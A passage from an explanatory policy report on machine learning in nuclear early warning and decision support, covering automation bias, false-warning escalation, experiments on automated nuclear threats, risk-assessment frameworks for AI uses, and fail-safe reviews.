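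The objection is strong against that statement but weaker against the American, British and French wording, because "informing" a decision plausibly includes early warning. Even so, an officer who only approves a score would count as a human in the loop. A more useful pledge would specify what the officer must be able to do. It could require the officer to examine data that the model has not processed, from at least one sensor, and to record a judgement before the warning goes to leaders. A rival could not easily verify this, but a government could audit its own crews.

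The existing pledges are still worth having because they rule out the most dangerous arrangement, in which software launches weapons by itself, and give officials grounds to refuse a system that comes close to it.

### Planted errors, first judgements and protected time

Crews rarely see a good system fail, so trainers can plant errors for them to find. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a classifier were wrong once in 1,000 cases and an officer reviewed twenty cases a shift, the officer would meet a real error about once in fifty shifts. One planted error a shift would keep officers in the habit of checking and show how often they defer to the classifier. But an officer who caught all of thirty planted errors could still be missing almost 10% of them in the long run.

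Planted errors would have to stay on separate equipment. On live screens, they could cause a repeat of the 1979 accident, and crews who expected tests there might dismiss a real warning as another test.

A second remedy is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This gives them a reason to look at the raw data and leaves a record of any disagreement. In both aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order helps.

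The time required seems manageable. At thirty seconds each, the 6,500 potential missile events that Space Force personnel follow each month would take about 54 hours of work, spread across all crews. Officers could also judge a random sample without the machine's help, plus every event that might lead to a conference with leaders. In a large attack, they would have to judge the overall pattern instead of each track.

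Showing operators the machine's reasoning is less dependable than making them verify its output themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs requiring such verification, and that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. In its 2026 call for fusion software, the Pentagon asks for a visible line of reasoning, which could lead an officer with two minutes to read it to trust the output too much.

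Neither training nor a first judgement helps much without time. For the Tornado, a short delay would probably have been enough. In nuclear warning, commanders could let officers report "unresolved, awaiting radar" instead of requiring them to rate every event as no, medium or high confidence by minute four. They could also forbid anyone to ask the president for a decision until the radar data had arrived, though that might leave only two minutes before the deadline for launching the silo-based missiles. A government that wanted to allow more time would have to accept that it might lose those missiles.

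## How a warning failure could affect strategic stability

A government can wait for radar confirmation if it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. That expectation underlies strategic stability, which has two parts. Crisis stability means that no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that none has reason to race to build more weapons. The same policy can help one and harm the other. For example, a country that doubles its missile force so that some missiles will survive any attack has less reason to fire early in a crisis, but its rival may build more missiles in response.

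Definitions of strategic stability vary. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, defines it only in terms of the incentive to strike first. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) mentions a much broader definition, the absence of any military conflict between nuclear-armed states. Warning software has little influence on most such conflicts, so the broader definition is a poor standard for judging the software.

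### From a false warning to a war

A false warning could cause a nuclear war only if it passed the checks on it and reached leaders during a crisis, and if those leaders believed that waiting was worse than acting. There is good evidence that false warnings occur, but very little about how leaders would respond to a convincing one.

Early-warning systems can produce false alarms, as they did in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Machine learning may remove some old causes of error while adding new ones, and nobody has shown that it makes false warnings more frequent overall.

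An officer who has learned to trust a fused score may pass on a false warning, and the wording on the screen can make this more likely. Petrov's system reported its highest level of confidence and displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green think a display that reported the flash itself would reduce automation bias (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). NTI (2025), a nuclear security non-profit, interviewed 32 experts because its advisers feared that new technology could corrupt the information people use to make decisions, even with a human in the loop.

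The main objection is that checks have kept every known false warning from leading to a launch. But that record is weaker evidence that checks would work in a system that merges the separate sensor data officers relied on.

*A false alarm reaches leaders in a crisis.* Crises are short, so a false alarm would rarely coincide with one if the two were unrelated. For a system that produces one serious false alarm a year, with crises taking up two weeks in every decade, the chance would be about 4% per decade. But the two may well be related, because forces on alert engage in unusual activity that seldom appears in the software's data. If false alarms were ten times more frequent in a crisis, the chance would be about 32% per decade.

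*Leaders believe that waiting is worse than acting.* Let p be the chance that the attack is real, W the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and D the extra harm that waiting would do if the attack were real. Launching is the lesser harm only if:

p > W ÷ (W + D)

D is only the additional damage caused by waiting, such as the loss of the silo-based missiles. It excludes the damage from warheads that will land whatever the leaders decide. If W is nine times as large as D, leaders should launch only if they are more than 90% sure that the attack is real. If W and D are equal, they need to be more than 50% sure.

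Leaders might think D is large because an attack could kill them or cut their communications before they could respond. The United States and Russia also keep missiles ready to launch on warning, which suggests their planners see some disadvantage in waiting. The strongest reason to doubt this is that both countries have submarines that would survive an attack, so D should be small compared with W. Horowitz and colleagues add that there are no known cases of accidental war, and cite a 1995 study by Dan Reiter that found that pre-emptive wars almost never happen.

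The Soviet Union apparently tried to make waiting less risky with a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. By the usual account, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the military leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said it was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service.

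As far as the public record shows, no leader has received a convincing warning of a full-scale attack, so what a leader would decide is the least certain part of the argument. Locks and codes against unauthorised launches would not stop a launch ordered because of a false warning, since the order would be genuine even though the reason for it was mistaken.

### Why better warning could prevent a war

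The opposite argument is that better warning removes much of the reason for a surprise attack. Striking silos and bomber bases makes sense only if the warheads arrive before the defender's missiles and bombers leave. If the attacker expects the other side to detect the launch within a minute, it must assume that bombers will take off and that some silos will be empty. The defender knows this too, so it has less reason to fear a surprise attack or to fire early on weak evidence.

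War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of uncrewed aircraft that could carry messages between leaders and their forces if an attack destroyed communications satellites. A president who expected to stay in contact with the submarines would have less to lose by waiting.

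Better software could also make each step toward war less likely. It would produce fewer false warnings and give officers clearer grounds for rejecting the rest. Chatham House argues that leaders could use any extra time to calm a crisis as well as to judge the warning. In peacetime, AI that found missile deployments and weapons factories in satellite images could help governments verify arms-control treaties. A government that can count its rival's weapons has less reason to build extra ones in case it has underestimated the rival's arsenal.

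The best-known false warnings happened without any machine learning, so refusing new software would not make the old system safe. If a model would have prevented some of those warnings, leaving it out also carries a risk.

### When each argument holds

The case for better warning depends on how the software performs in a crisis, which peacetime tests cannot establish. It also depends on how leaders respond when alarms become rarer. If they become much more willing to believe each alarm, that could cancel the benefit.

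How a government uses the warning matters just as much. It could send bombers into the air and move its leaders to safety, and it can reverse both steps if the alarm is false. These steps would deter a surprise attack with much less risk than a launch, although a rival might mistake them for preparations to strike first. If the government relies instead on threatening to fire its silo-based missiles before they are hit, better warning makes that threat more credible but also makes an undetected error more dangerous.

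The same classifier could be stabilising in one country and dangerous in another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, recommends evaluating the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture. The argument for danger is strongest where weapons are vulnerable, forces are on high alert and officers have no separate data to check a warning against, while the argument for stability is strongest where a country could absorb an attack and still retaliate.

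The countries most likely to adopt risky automation may be those least able to tolerate its errors. Secure countries can be cautious, but Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to find automation more attractive, because speed seems more valuable to them.

A speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) imagines that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising at first, but less so once people understood how to use it. That is plausible for routine work such as sorting tracks, which crews practise daily, but less plausible for judging a large attack, which nobody has experienced.

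### The fear of missing an attack

Fear of missing an attack can affect stability long before any attack occurs. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials feared their military would fail to detect a sudden strike with few visible signs, and that China invested in AI decision aids partly for this reason.

A government that fears missing an attack could accept weaker evidence of one, keep its forces on higher alert or build more missiles. Accepting weaker evidence produces more false alarms, higher alert leaves less time to correct them, and building more missiles can start an arms race. Software that reduced missed attacks without simply lowering its reporting threshold could make all three responses less attractive.

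A country with secure submarines could still retaliate if its warning system missed an attack. But its leaders would learn of the attack from the explosions, perhaps without a reliable record of where the missiles came from. In a crisis, they would probably blame the rival they already suspected, even if another country had fired.

### What a rival believes

Governments respond to what they think a rival's system can do, which may differ from what it does. Suppose Russia believed that American software could follow every Russian mobile missile launcher. Russia might build more launchers or plan to fire them earlier, even if the software lost track of them whenever they entered a forest.

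The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports Shanahan's view that the widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces is especially destabilising. SIPRI expects key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller forces may become more vulnerable. SIPRI also suggests that concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. If so, expected improvements in software may already be contributing to an arms race, although no one has yet shown that they work.

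If a rival wrongly believes that a warning system is also meant for finding targets, that belief is hard to correct. The rival can see a radar from space and estimate its range, but it cannot see what a classifier does with the data. The same software that combines sensor data to detect a launch might also help to find launchers beforehand. A government could prove that its model was only for warning by revealing how the model worked, but that would help the rival to deceive the model.

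A rival that believes the system is unreliable might cancel a missile test during a crisis to avoid a misunderstanding, which would be stabilising. But it might instead prepare to fire first, fearing that the other side would launch by mistake. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that reckless use of AI would add new uncertainties to nuclear deterrence. Some uncertainty can discourage an attack, but a country cannot control how its rival will react.

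### Saving minutes and losing them again

AI could save about three minutes at the start of the warning process, but this helps leaders only if that time isn't lost elsewhere. According to SIPRI, AI in conventional forces could speed up fighting and leave less time for decisions. If warning software saved two minutes but faster enemy operations brought the deadline forward by three, leaders would have one minute less than before.

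Automated stock trading shows how quickly interacting systems can do damage. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. It later recovered, but there would be no such recovery after a nuclear exchange. The comparison is limited because trading programs could act by themselves, while warning software normally informs people who then decide.

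Armed forces can also save time in the launch process. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports from the 1990s that American and Russian missiles could switch from peacetime settings to wartime targets in about ten seconds. This could give leaders more time to decide, but only if commanders moved the decision deadline back instead of using the time to prepare more attack options. Removing launch steps also leaves fewer chances for someone to notice that the warning is false.

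### Predicting a launch before it happens

Some military planners want to stop missiles before they leave the ground, an approach known as "left of launch". The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo about American missile defence. The methods now include cyberattacks, sabotage and pre-emptive strikes on launchers. All of them require a judgement that a launch is coming, so they depend on strategic warning.

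A wrong prediction is harder to expose than a false detection. If a satellite reports a missile that does not exist, the radars will detect nothing and no warhead will arrive. But if software predicts an attack within a week, a quiet first day is only weak evidence that the prediction was wrong. A government that bombs the other side's launchers on the second day may never find out whether the prediction was right.

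The evidence before an attack is also ambiguous. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears an attack and is preparing to retaliate. Suppose country A disperses its launchers to protect them. Country B's software classifies this as preparation for an attack, so B raises its own alert level. A's software then detects B's preparations, and each country's precautions become evidence for the other's prediction of an attack.

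The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and show leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's output reinforced those fears. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83. VRYAN did not use machine learning, and it was only one influence on leaders who already distrusted Washington. But a modern model would also reinforce leaders' fears if analysts selected inputs that matched them.

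Rhombus Power, the contractor that claims to have predicted the invasion of Ukraine, made about 32,000 predictions with one product in 2023, and 78% of them were accurate, according to The New Republic. That figure does not show how well the product would predict a nuclear attack, because most of the predictions probably concerned much more common events. If a rival prepared an attack in one week out of 1,000, and software classified 78% of weeks correctly whether or not an attack was being prepared, only about one in 280 of its warnings would be right.

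Prediction can also prevent a mistake. Rhombus officials said their software had helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it resembled. Their account lacks independent confirmation, but using predictions to calm a crisis is safer than using them to justify an attack. Officials who are wrongly reassured can still watch for a launch, while bombing a missile base because of a false prediction may start the war they wanted to avoid.

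### India and Pakistan compared with the United States and Russia

India and Pakistan would have far less time to react to each other's missiles than the United States and Russia. By a rough calculation, a missile fired 700 kilometres, about the distance from Islamabad to Delhi, spends a little over six minutes in free flight on its most efficient path. On Blair's timeline for the United States, officers have only just reported their confidence in the warning by then, and staff are still contacting the president.

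A minute or two saved by software would therefore be a larger share of the time available to India or Pakistan, but would still hardly leave enough time for a conference and a considered decision. Neither country is publicly known to have the satellites and radars that the United States uses to check one kind of sensor against another. Having few sensors makes a model that extracts more from weak signals attractive, but it also leaves officers with less independent evidence to catch the model's mistakes.

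Other differences reduce the danger. India normally stores its warheads separately from its launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI, so it would need longer to respond to a false warning. Fallout could also make a government reluctant to use nuclear weapons against a neighbour. These protections are weaker in a crisis, when a government might mount warheads on missiles and its rival might detect it doing so.

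The United States and Russia have more sensors than India and Pakistan, longer missile flight times, and larger forces that are harder to destroy. They are better able to wait, yet they keep missiles ready for launch on warning. A bad classifier matters most for them in the minutes after a launch alert. India and Pakistan have much less time to respond, so a mistaken prediction before any launch may be the greater danger there. Their smaller and less varied forces could also make either government more afraid of losing its weapons to a first strike.

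### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

A country might also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. A leader who threatens to use them against another nuclear power may be bluffing, because retaliation could destroy both countries. Fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares automating the weapons to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

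They tested the idea with a fictional crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin retains the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO action. Both versions state that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

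Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it. In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two versions. In February 2024, about 1,060 others took part in a second experiment, which no longer stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read both versions in random order.

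The table shows the effect of automation compared with the same threat under Putin's control. The results for the second and third experiments come from the 2025 preprint.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's line | Higher; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Higher, but not statistically significant | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale, statistically significant |
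| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The public found automated threats more credible in both experiments, but members of parliament did not. The members put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made the members less certain of their estimates or given them a better excuse to back down, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

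Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That summary oversimplifies the results for the members of parliament. That experiment's statistical tests also appear to have covered only effects in the predicted direction, which makes a small difference more likely to count as statistically significant.

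Participants in the scenario were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system, which removed a major difficulty. In reality, Russia would have to convince NATO that the software existed, was switched on and had no hidden way for Putin to stop it. Horowitz and colleagues compare an unproven claim of this kind to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it from the car, and so loses control without persuading the opponent.

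Few specialists want automated launch, though Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need such a system to guarantee retaliation. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how crises escalate. But he thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good to strategic stability.

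Schwartz and Horowitz leave early warning to future research, and their experiments do not show how people would respond to AI that only helps officers assess a warning. But in their scenario, a warning system triggers a nuclear launch, so a false detection could immediately cause one without an officer or a president first believing it.

If a government threatened to launch weapons automatically when its software detected an attack, making that software more reliable could weaken the threat. Fewer false detections would make an accidental launch less likely, but fear of such an accident might be one reason an opponent backs down. A government that wanted to exploit this fear would have little reason to publish evidence that its warnings were accurate.

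## Frameworks that sort uses of AI by benefit and risk

A government considering new warning software has to weigh the software's errors, officers' trust in it and rivals' reactions, but it has reliable numbers for almost none of these. Several researchers have therefore proposed frameworks that sort uses of AI by qualitative judgments instead of probabilities. An analyst lists the possible uses and judges how much each would help, how likely it is to fail and how severe a failure would be. The analyst then recommends accepting, limiting or refusing each use.

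Organisations often record such judgements in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. If a use of AI has a medium likelihood of failure and the failure would be of high severity, it goes in the square where that row and column meet. The colour of the square shows the overall risk rating.

The frameworks are easiest to compare when applied to specific software, such as a filter that marks infrared tracks as probably false, a fusion model that turns satellite and radar data into one score, and a language model that briefs commanders.

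### The main proposals

Hruby and Miller (2021) offered an early framework in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They placed five uses of AI on a chart of benefit against risk, with no numbers on either axis, and used colour to show the likely effect on strategic stability. They rated AI that keeps communications working most favourably, because it could detect cyberattacks and reroute messages around damaged links. They rated automated retaliatory launch least favourably and urged governments to avoid it. They also recommended banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons until engineers understand the technology better.

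They thought AI in early warning would probably be stabilising with today's satellites and radars if governments managed its risks, because it could combine data faster and distinguish missiles from other objects. But with many new sensors, they thought it might also reveal mobile missiles preparing to launch, which could push a country with a small arsenal towards firing early.

Hruby and Miller are less consistent on decision support. Their summary calls it "relatively low risk" and likely stabilising, for example when software shows that no massive attack is under way while panic spreads on social media. But when they compare all five uses, they advise considering its risks closely. They also warn that a wrong analysis could pass from software for conventional forces into a nuclear system.

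Saltini's report for the European Leadership Network, *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (2023), laid the basis for a more general method. In a later policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she argues that the risk depends on at least three things: the model's characteristics, where it is used within NC3 or a neighbouring system, and the human control and backup around it.

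Saltini separates rule-based software and simple machine learning from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and includes language models. She says advanced deep-learning models make confident errors, reason in ways people cannot trace, give hackers new ways in, and may behave in ways that do not match human values. She considers today's models unfit for high-stakes military work such as nuclear operations. She thinks AI helps most in narrow tasks with oversight and a built-in backup. The same weakness can be harmless or even useful elsewhere. For example, a model that invents events could help officers practise for surprises in a war game.

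The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, uses a broader framework in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025). It divides the subject into NC3 itself, the structure of the nuclear balance, and the ways AI in conventional forces could create nuclear risks. CNAS argues that the risk in each area depends on the role people play, whether AI favours attack or defence, and how far AI becomes a single point of failure, meaning a component that can bring down or mislead the whole system by itself.

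In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University bases his analysis on five principles. People remain the most important part of nuclear command. Governments should judge AI together with the forces and plans it would serve. They should not rely on treaties to restrain a rival's AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and a determined government could disguise the code. Governments can still limit their own use of AI. They can also use AI to strengthen human control, for example by having it flag warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons.

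Lin lists six conditions to guide that restraint, each of which makes a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to the three test cases, and its answers are inferences from the evidence on each kind of software.

| Lin's condition | Filter that marks tracks | Fusion model with one score | Language model that briefs commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | No | No | No |
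| Companies pursue something similar | Yes, such as fraud detection | Yes, such as driverless cars | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | No | No | Only before a launch |
| Known facts show whether the output was right | Yes, for single launches | No, if it scores the chance of an attack | No, if it judges a rival's intentions |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if officers still see each sensor | Yes |
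| Something independent can limit the worst outcome | Yes, the radars | Only if radar data stay separate | Only if officers read the source reports |

The filter meets four conditions outright, the language model two and the fusion model one. How a system is designed can matter as much as which use is chosen. The fusion model would meet three conditions instead of one if the satellite and radar data remained separately visible. The language model would meet four instead of two if it were used only for strategic warning, by officers who read its sources.

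A policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, would replace some of this judgement with tests. Its author treats early warning and decision support as higher-stakes uses than modelling how warheads age. The memo proposes a standard assessment of three hazards:

- To measure how often a model confidently produces false content, testers would use data like those it will receive in service, some of which may be highly sensitive.
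- To measure how far people rely on the model, they would observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- To measure security, they would simulate attacks on the software and observe how both it and its operators respond.

These tests suit the language model best, because the hazards in the memo are largely those of generative AI, which produces new text or images. A filter does not invent documents, so its testers would mainly need to know how many false tracks it passes and how many real missiles it marks as false.

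In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than sixty people from government, industry, research and philanthropy. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they grouped possible uses of AI into eight functions, including research, maintenance, monitoring, planning and decision-making. Participants thought using AI in research might be less risky, while using it to support decisions could present "extreme risks". They also thought using AI to combine early-warning data might make accidental errors worse.

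Austin Long, a former strategic-stability official at the Pentagon's Joint Staff, took a milder view in a background paper for the same meeting. He thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI that combines warning data is "likely modest" compared with the risk from the current, partly automated system.

Long also breaks decision support into steps. American presidents already have the Black Book, a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. After that, the software could offer information the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally it could recommend actions with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before.

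### Where the verdicts differ

An asterisk in the next table marks a verdict inferred from a source's criteria or from its view of a similar use.

| Source | Filter | Fusion model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hruby and Miller | Likely stabilising with today's sensors* | Likely stabilising with today's sensors | Relatively low risk, but needs close consideration* |
| Saltini | Favourable if it has a backup* | Less favourable, since one error affects the whole assessment* | Unfit at present |
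| CNAS | Lower risk while radars can expose its errors* | High risk if it becomes a single point of failure* | Depends on how far people rely on it* |
| Lin | Meets four of six conditions* | Meets one* | Meets two* |
| Federation memo | High stakes, so test first* | High stakes, so test first* | High stakes, so test first* |
| Federation participants | Governments can reduce the risk* | May make accidental errors worse | Possibly extreme risk* |
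| Long | Probably helpful* | Modest risk compared with today's system | Riskier with each step towards advice* |

The frameworks disagree most about language models, and much of that disagreement comes from a change in technology. In 2021 Hruby and Miller were thinking of software that picked out frames of drone video for a person to examine, or calculated the effects of a nuclear explosion. The first widely used chatbots appeared the following year, and "decision support" now includes software that can invent a fact and present it fluently, as a chatbot did with the cargo of the Chinese ship.

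Long and the other participants seem to have different situations in mind when they discuss fusion. Long relies on the extensive data from past launches and compares AI with a system that already makes mistakes. His argument is fair for routine launches, but no such data exist for a large attack. He also suggests adding intelligence about how ready a rival's forces are. In a crisis, that information could raise the score of a false track just when leaders were most inclined to believe it. The participants' warning fits a crisis better, although the Federation's summary contains no figures or mechanism to support it.

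The sources' assessments are most similar for the filter, but this agreement depends on the filter's design. A filter that hid tracks instead of marking them would rate worse under both Long's and Saltini's criteria.

### What the labels hide

A risk matrix can rank two uses in the wrong order. Suppose analysts rate an error's likelihood "medium" if it has a 1–10% chance of happening in a year, and "high" if the chance is greater. They rate its severity "medium" if between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 such errors would lead to a nuclear launch. The figures below are invented.

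| | Chance of a serious error in a year | Chance that the error leads to a launch | Labels (likelihood, severity) | Chance of a launch in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 11% | 1.1 in 10,000 | High, medium | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Fusion model | 9% | 9 in 10,000 | Medium, medium | 8.1 in 100,000 |

The matrix ranks the filter as more dangerous than the fusion model, although the fusion model is almost seven times as likely to cause a launch. This happens because the labels put 9% and 11% in different bands but 1.1 and 9 in 10,000 in the same one. More bands would make such reversals smaller, but analysts would need to know the numbers more precisely.

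The lowest probability band is a particular problem for nuclear risks. If "low" means less than 1% a year, a use with a one in 200 annual chance of disaster gets the same label as one with a chance of one in a million. Severity labels do little to distinguish the two uses if nuclear war is the worst outcome of both. The labels also don't show how confident the analysts were, so readers can't tell a guess from a measurement.

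Lin's count avoids some of this false precision, but it gives all six of his criteria equal weight. He calls them "incommensurate", meaning that no common unit can measure them all, yet he advises that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. The existence of a similar commercial product therefore counts as much as the consequences of a mistake. The language model scores higher than the fusion model only because the rest of the system would work without it, which does not make its errors any less harmful.

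### Uses that undermine each other's safeguards

Ratings made one at a time can also conflict, even if each was reasonable when analysts made it. The filter looks acceptable partly because the radars can expose its errors a few minutes later. If the government then approves a fusion model that shows officers only one score, the officers can no longer see the radar data separately, and they lose the safeguard that partly justified the filter's rating.

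The fusion model could also be overconfident if its developers trained it on tracks that had already passed the filter, since it might learn that most such tracks are real. If a language model then described the fusion model's output in fluent prose, the description would appear to confirm the warning without adding any evidence.

*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) contains a self-assessment for states, designed with such combined effects in mind. Long likewise wants governments to evaluate AI across all the functions of nuclear command together. He notes that software that quickly drafts new attack plans could cause trouble for the people who must choose among them.

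Checking every combination would be impossible. Hruby and Miller put the number of individual systems in American NC3 at more than 200, which makes at least 19,900 pairs. Shanahan adds that even the fullest descriptions of NC3 omit many of the systems involved, as well as a huge number of networks and sensors outside it. A more practical check is to list the safeguards each rating depends on and repeat the rating when another project changes one of them.

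Staff can also give software new tasks after it has been approved. They might adopt a language model to search documents, then have it summarise them, and eventually use the summaries as the briefing. The Federation calls this function creep and proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and new permission before each move to a more sensitive task.

### Different forces, different ratings

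Lin uses silo-based missiles as an example of how a country's forces affect the danger of a false alarm. A government that gave up these missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous even with the same software. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

A system's rating should also depend on how a country handles warnings. According to Hruby and Miller, American analysts try to confirm a satellite alert before it goes to political leaders. In Russia, an automated warning goes to the leadership while the duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking it. A false alarm in Russia can therefore advance without an officer's support unless an officer objects. If that description is still accurate, a fusion model used in Russia should be rated worse than an equally reliable one used in the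 United States.

Outsiders often can't establish facts like these. Saltini notes that governments classify most information about NC3, and that each country adapts its system to its own forces and doctrine. Even the Space Force's experimental filter is hard to rate from public sources. The service and the contractor gave different accounts of whether operators still see the tracks the filter rejects, so an outside analyst may base a rating on a wrong description of the software.

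A rating made inside the government would rest on better information but might be less independent. Under the Federation memo's plan, Strategic Command would help write the assessment, help carry it out and then operate the software. It should take part because it knows how crews work, but someone with no stake in the project should be able to fail the software.

### Why a rough ranking can still help

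The frameworks can still be useful despite these weaknesses, because the alternative may be a precise number that someone has guessed. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. To apply such a limit, a government would have to estimate that probability. If it cannot, rating the risk "high" may mislead leaders less than guessing 0.3%.

Coarse labels also work well when the differences between uses are large. An analyst doesn't need an exact probability to see that software that launches missiles by itself is more dangerous than software that predicts when a part will wear out. Hruby and Miller, the Federation's participants and Long all put launch without human control at or near the dangerous end, although they disagree about fusion and decision support. Their agreement is better evidence than any single ranking, but experts who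 read each other's work can share a mistake.

A framework also helps by making people specify what they are discussing. The Federation's participants found it unproductive to debate "AI" as a single thing, and recommended naming the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. A government could then attach conditions to its verdict, for example by accepting a filter only if officers can always see the tracks it has marked.

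The frameworks are therefore most useful for ruling out the worst uses and choosing which of the others to test first. They are a much weaker basis for approving a use near the centre of the warning system, where a "medium" rating could mean either an improvement on the present system or a serious new danger.

### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can examine their nuclear weapon systems as a whole instead of assessing one use of AI at a time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes periodic, comprehensive fail-safe reviews, in which a country looks for weaknesses in these systems and practical ways to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of the weapons. Each country can conduct its own review without negotiating with a rival.

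In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that these reviews should include AI. Her reasons are that AI affects many connected systems at once and that commercial firms develop most of it outside direct government control. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

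Williams also questions three assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before deployment. All three are doubtful for a trained fusion model. It may not behave as intended on unfamiliar data, an officer may merely approve its score, and no one can test it on a real large attack.

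Independent reviewers with security clearances could address two of the frameworks' main weaknesses. They could see the actual software and the procedures around it, and check whether two projects relied on the same safeguard. CNAS also recommends that reviews of the American arsenal consider AI.

A review limited to faulty weapons and stolen codes could miss a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning, since that launch would be neither unauthorised nor accidental in the mechanical sense. Williams's definition also covers "inadvertent" use, which would include a deliberate launch based on a mistake.

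Warning models can also change between periodic reviews. Congress required an independent American review in the 2022 defence authorisation act, after NTI worked with it on the idea, and the review ended in 2024. If developers had updated a warning model monthly over those two years, it would have gone through about two dozen versions. A periodic review would need to set rules for updates between reviews, such as the Federation's firebreaks.

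The American review covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, and Congress received a briefing on it. A federal advisory committee on nuclear fail-safe also produced a final report. NTI's account gives the review's dates and scope but not its findings, so it does not show how closely the reviewers examined AI.

Since 2023, NTI and its partners have held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia is not on that list, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, signed a 2023 statement on advancing fail-safe measures worldwide. NTI does not report that any of the five countries has since completed its own review.

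## Estimating the risk: fault trees, test limits and a worked decision

Reviewers who can see the real software and its records could estimate how often a warning failure would lead to a launch, rather than only rating the risk low, medium or high. They would have to find the ways a launch could happen and put a probability on each. Engineers have good methods for finding them, but estimating the probabilities requires numbers that are mostly secret or that nobody has measured.

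### Finding the ways to fail

*Failure mode and effects analysis* starts from the parts. An engineer lists each component, each way it could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. For a filter on infrared tracks, one entry might be that it hides a real missile, which only the radars would then detect. Each entry covers a single fault, so engineers can easily overlook combinations of small ones.

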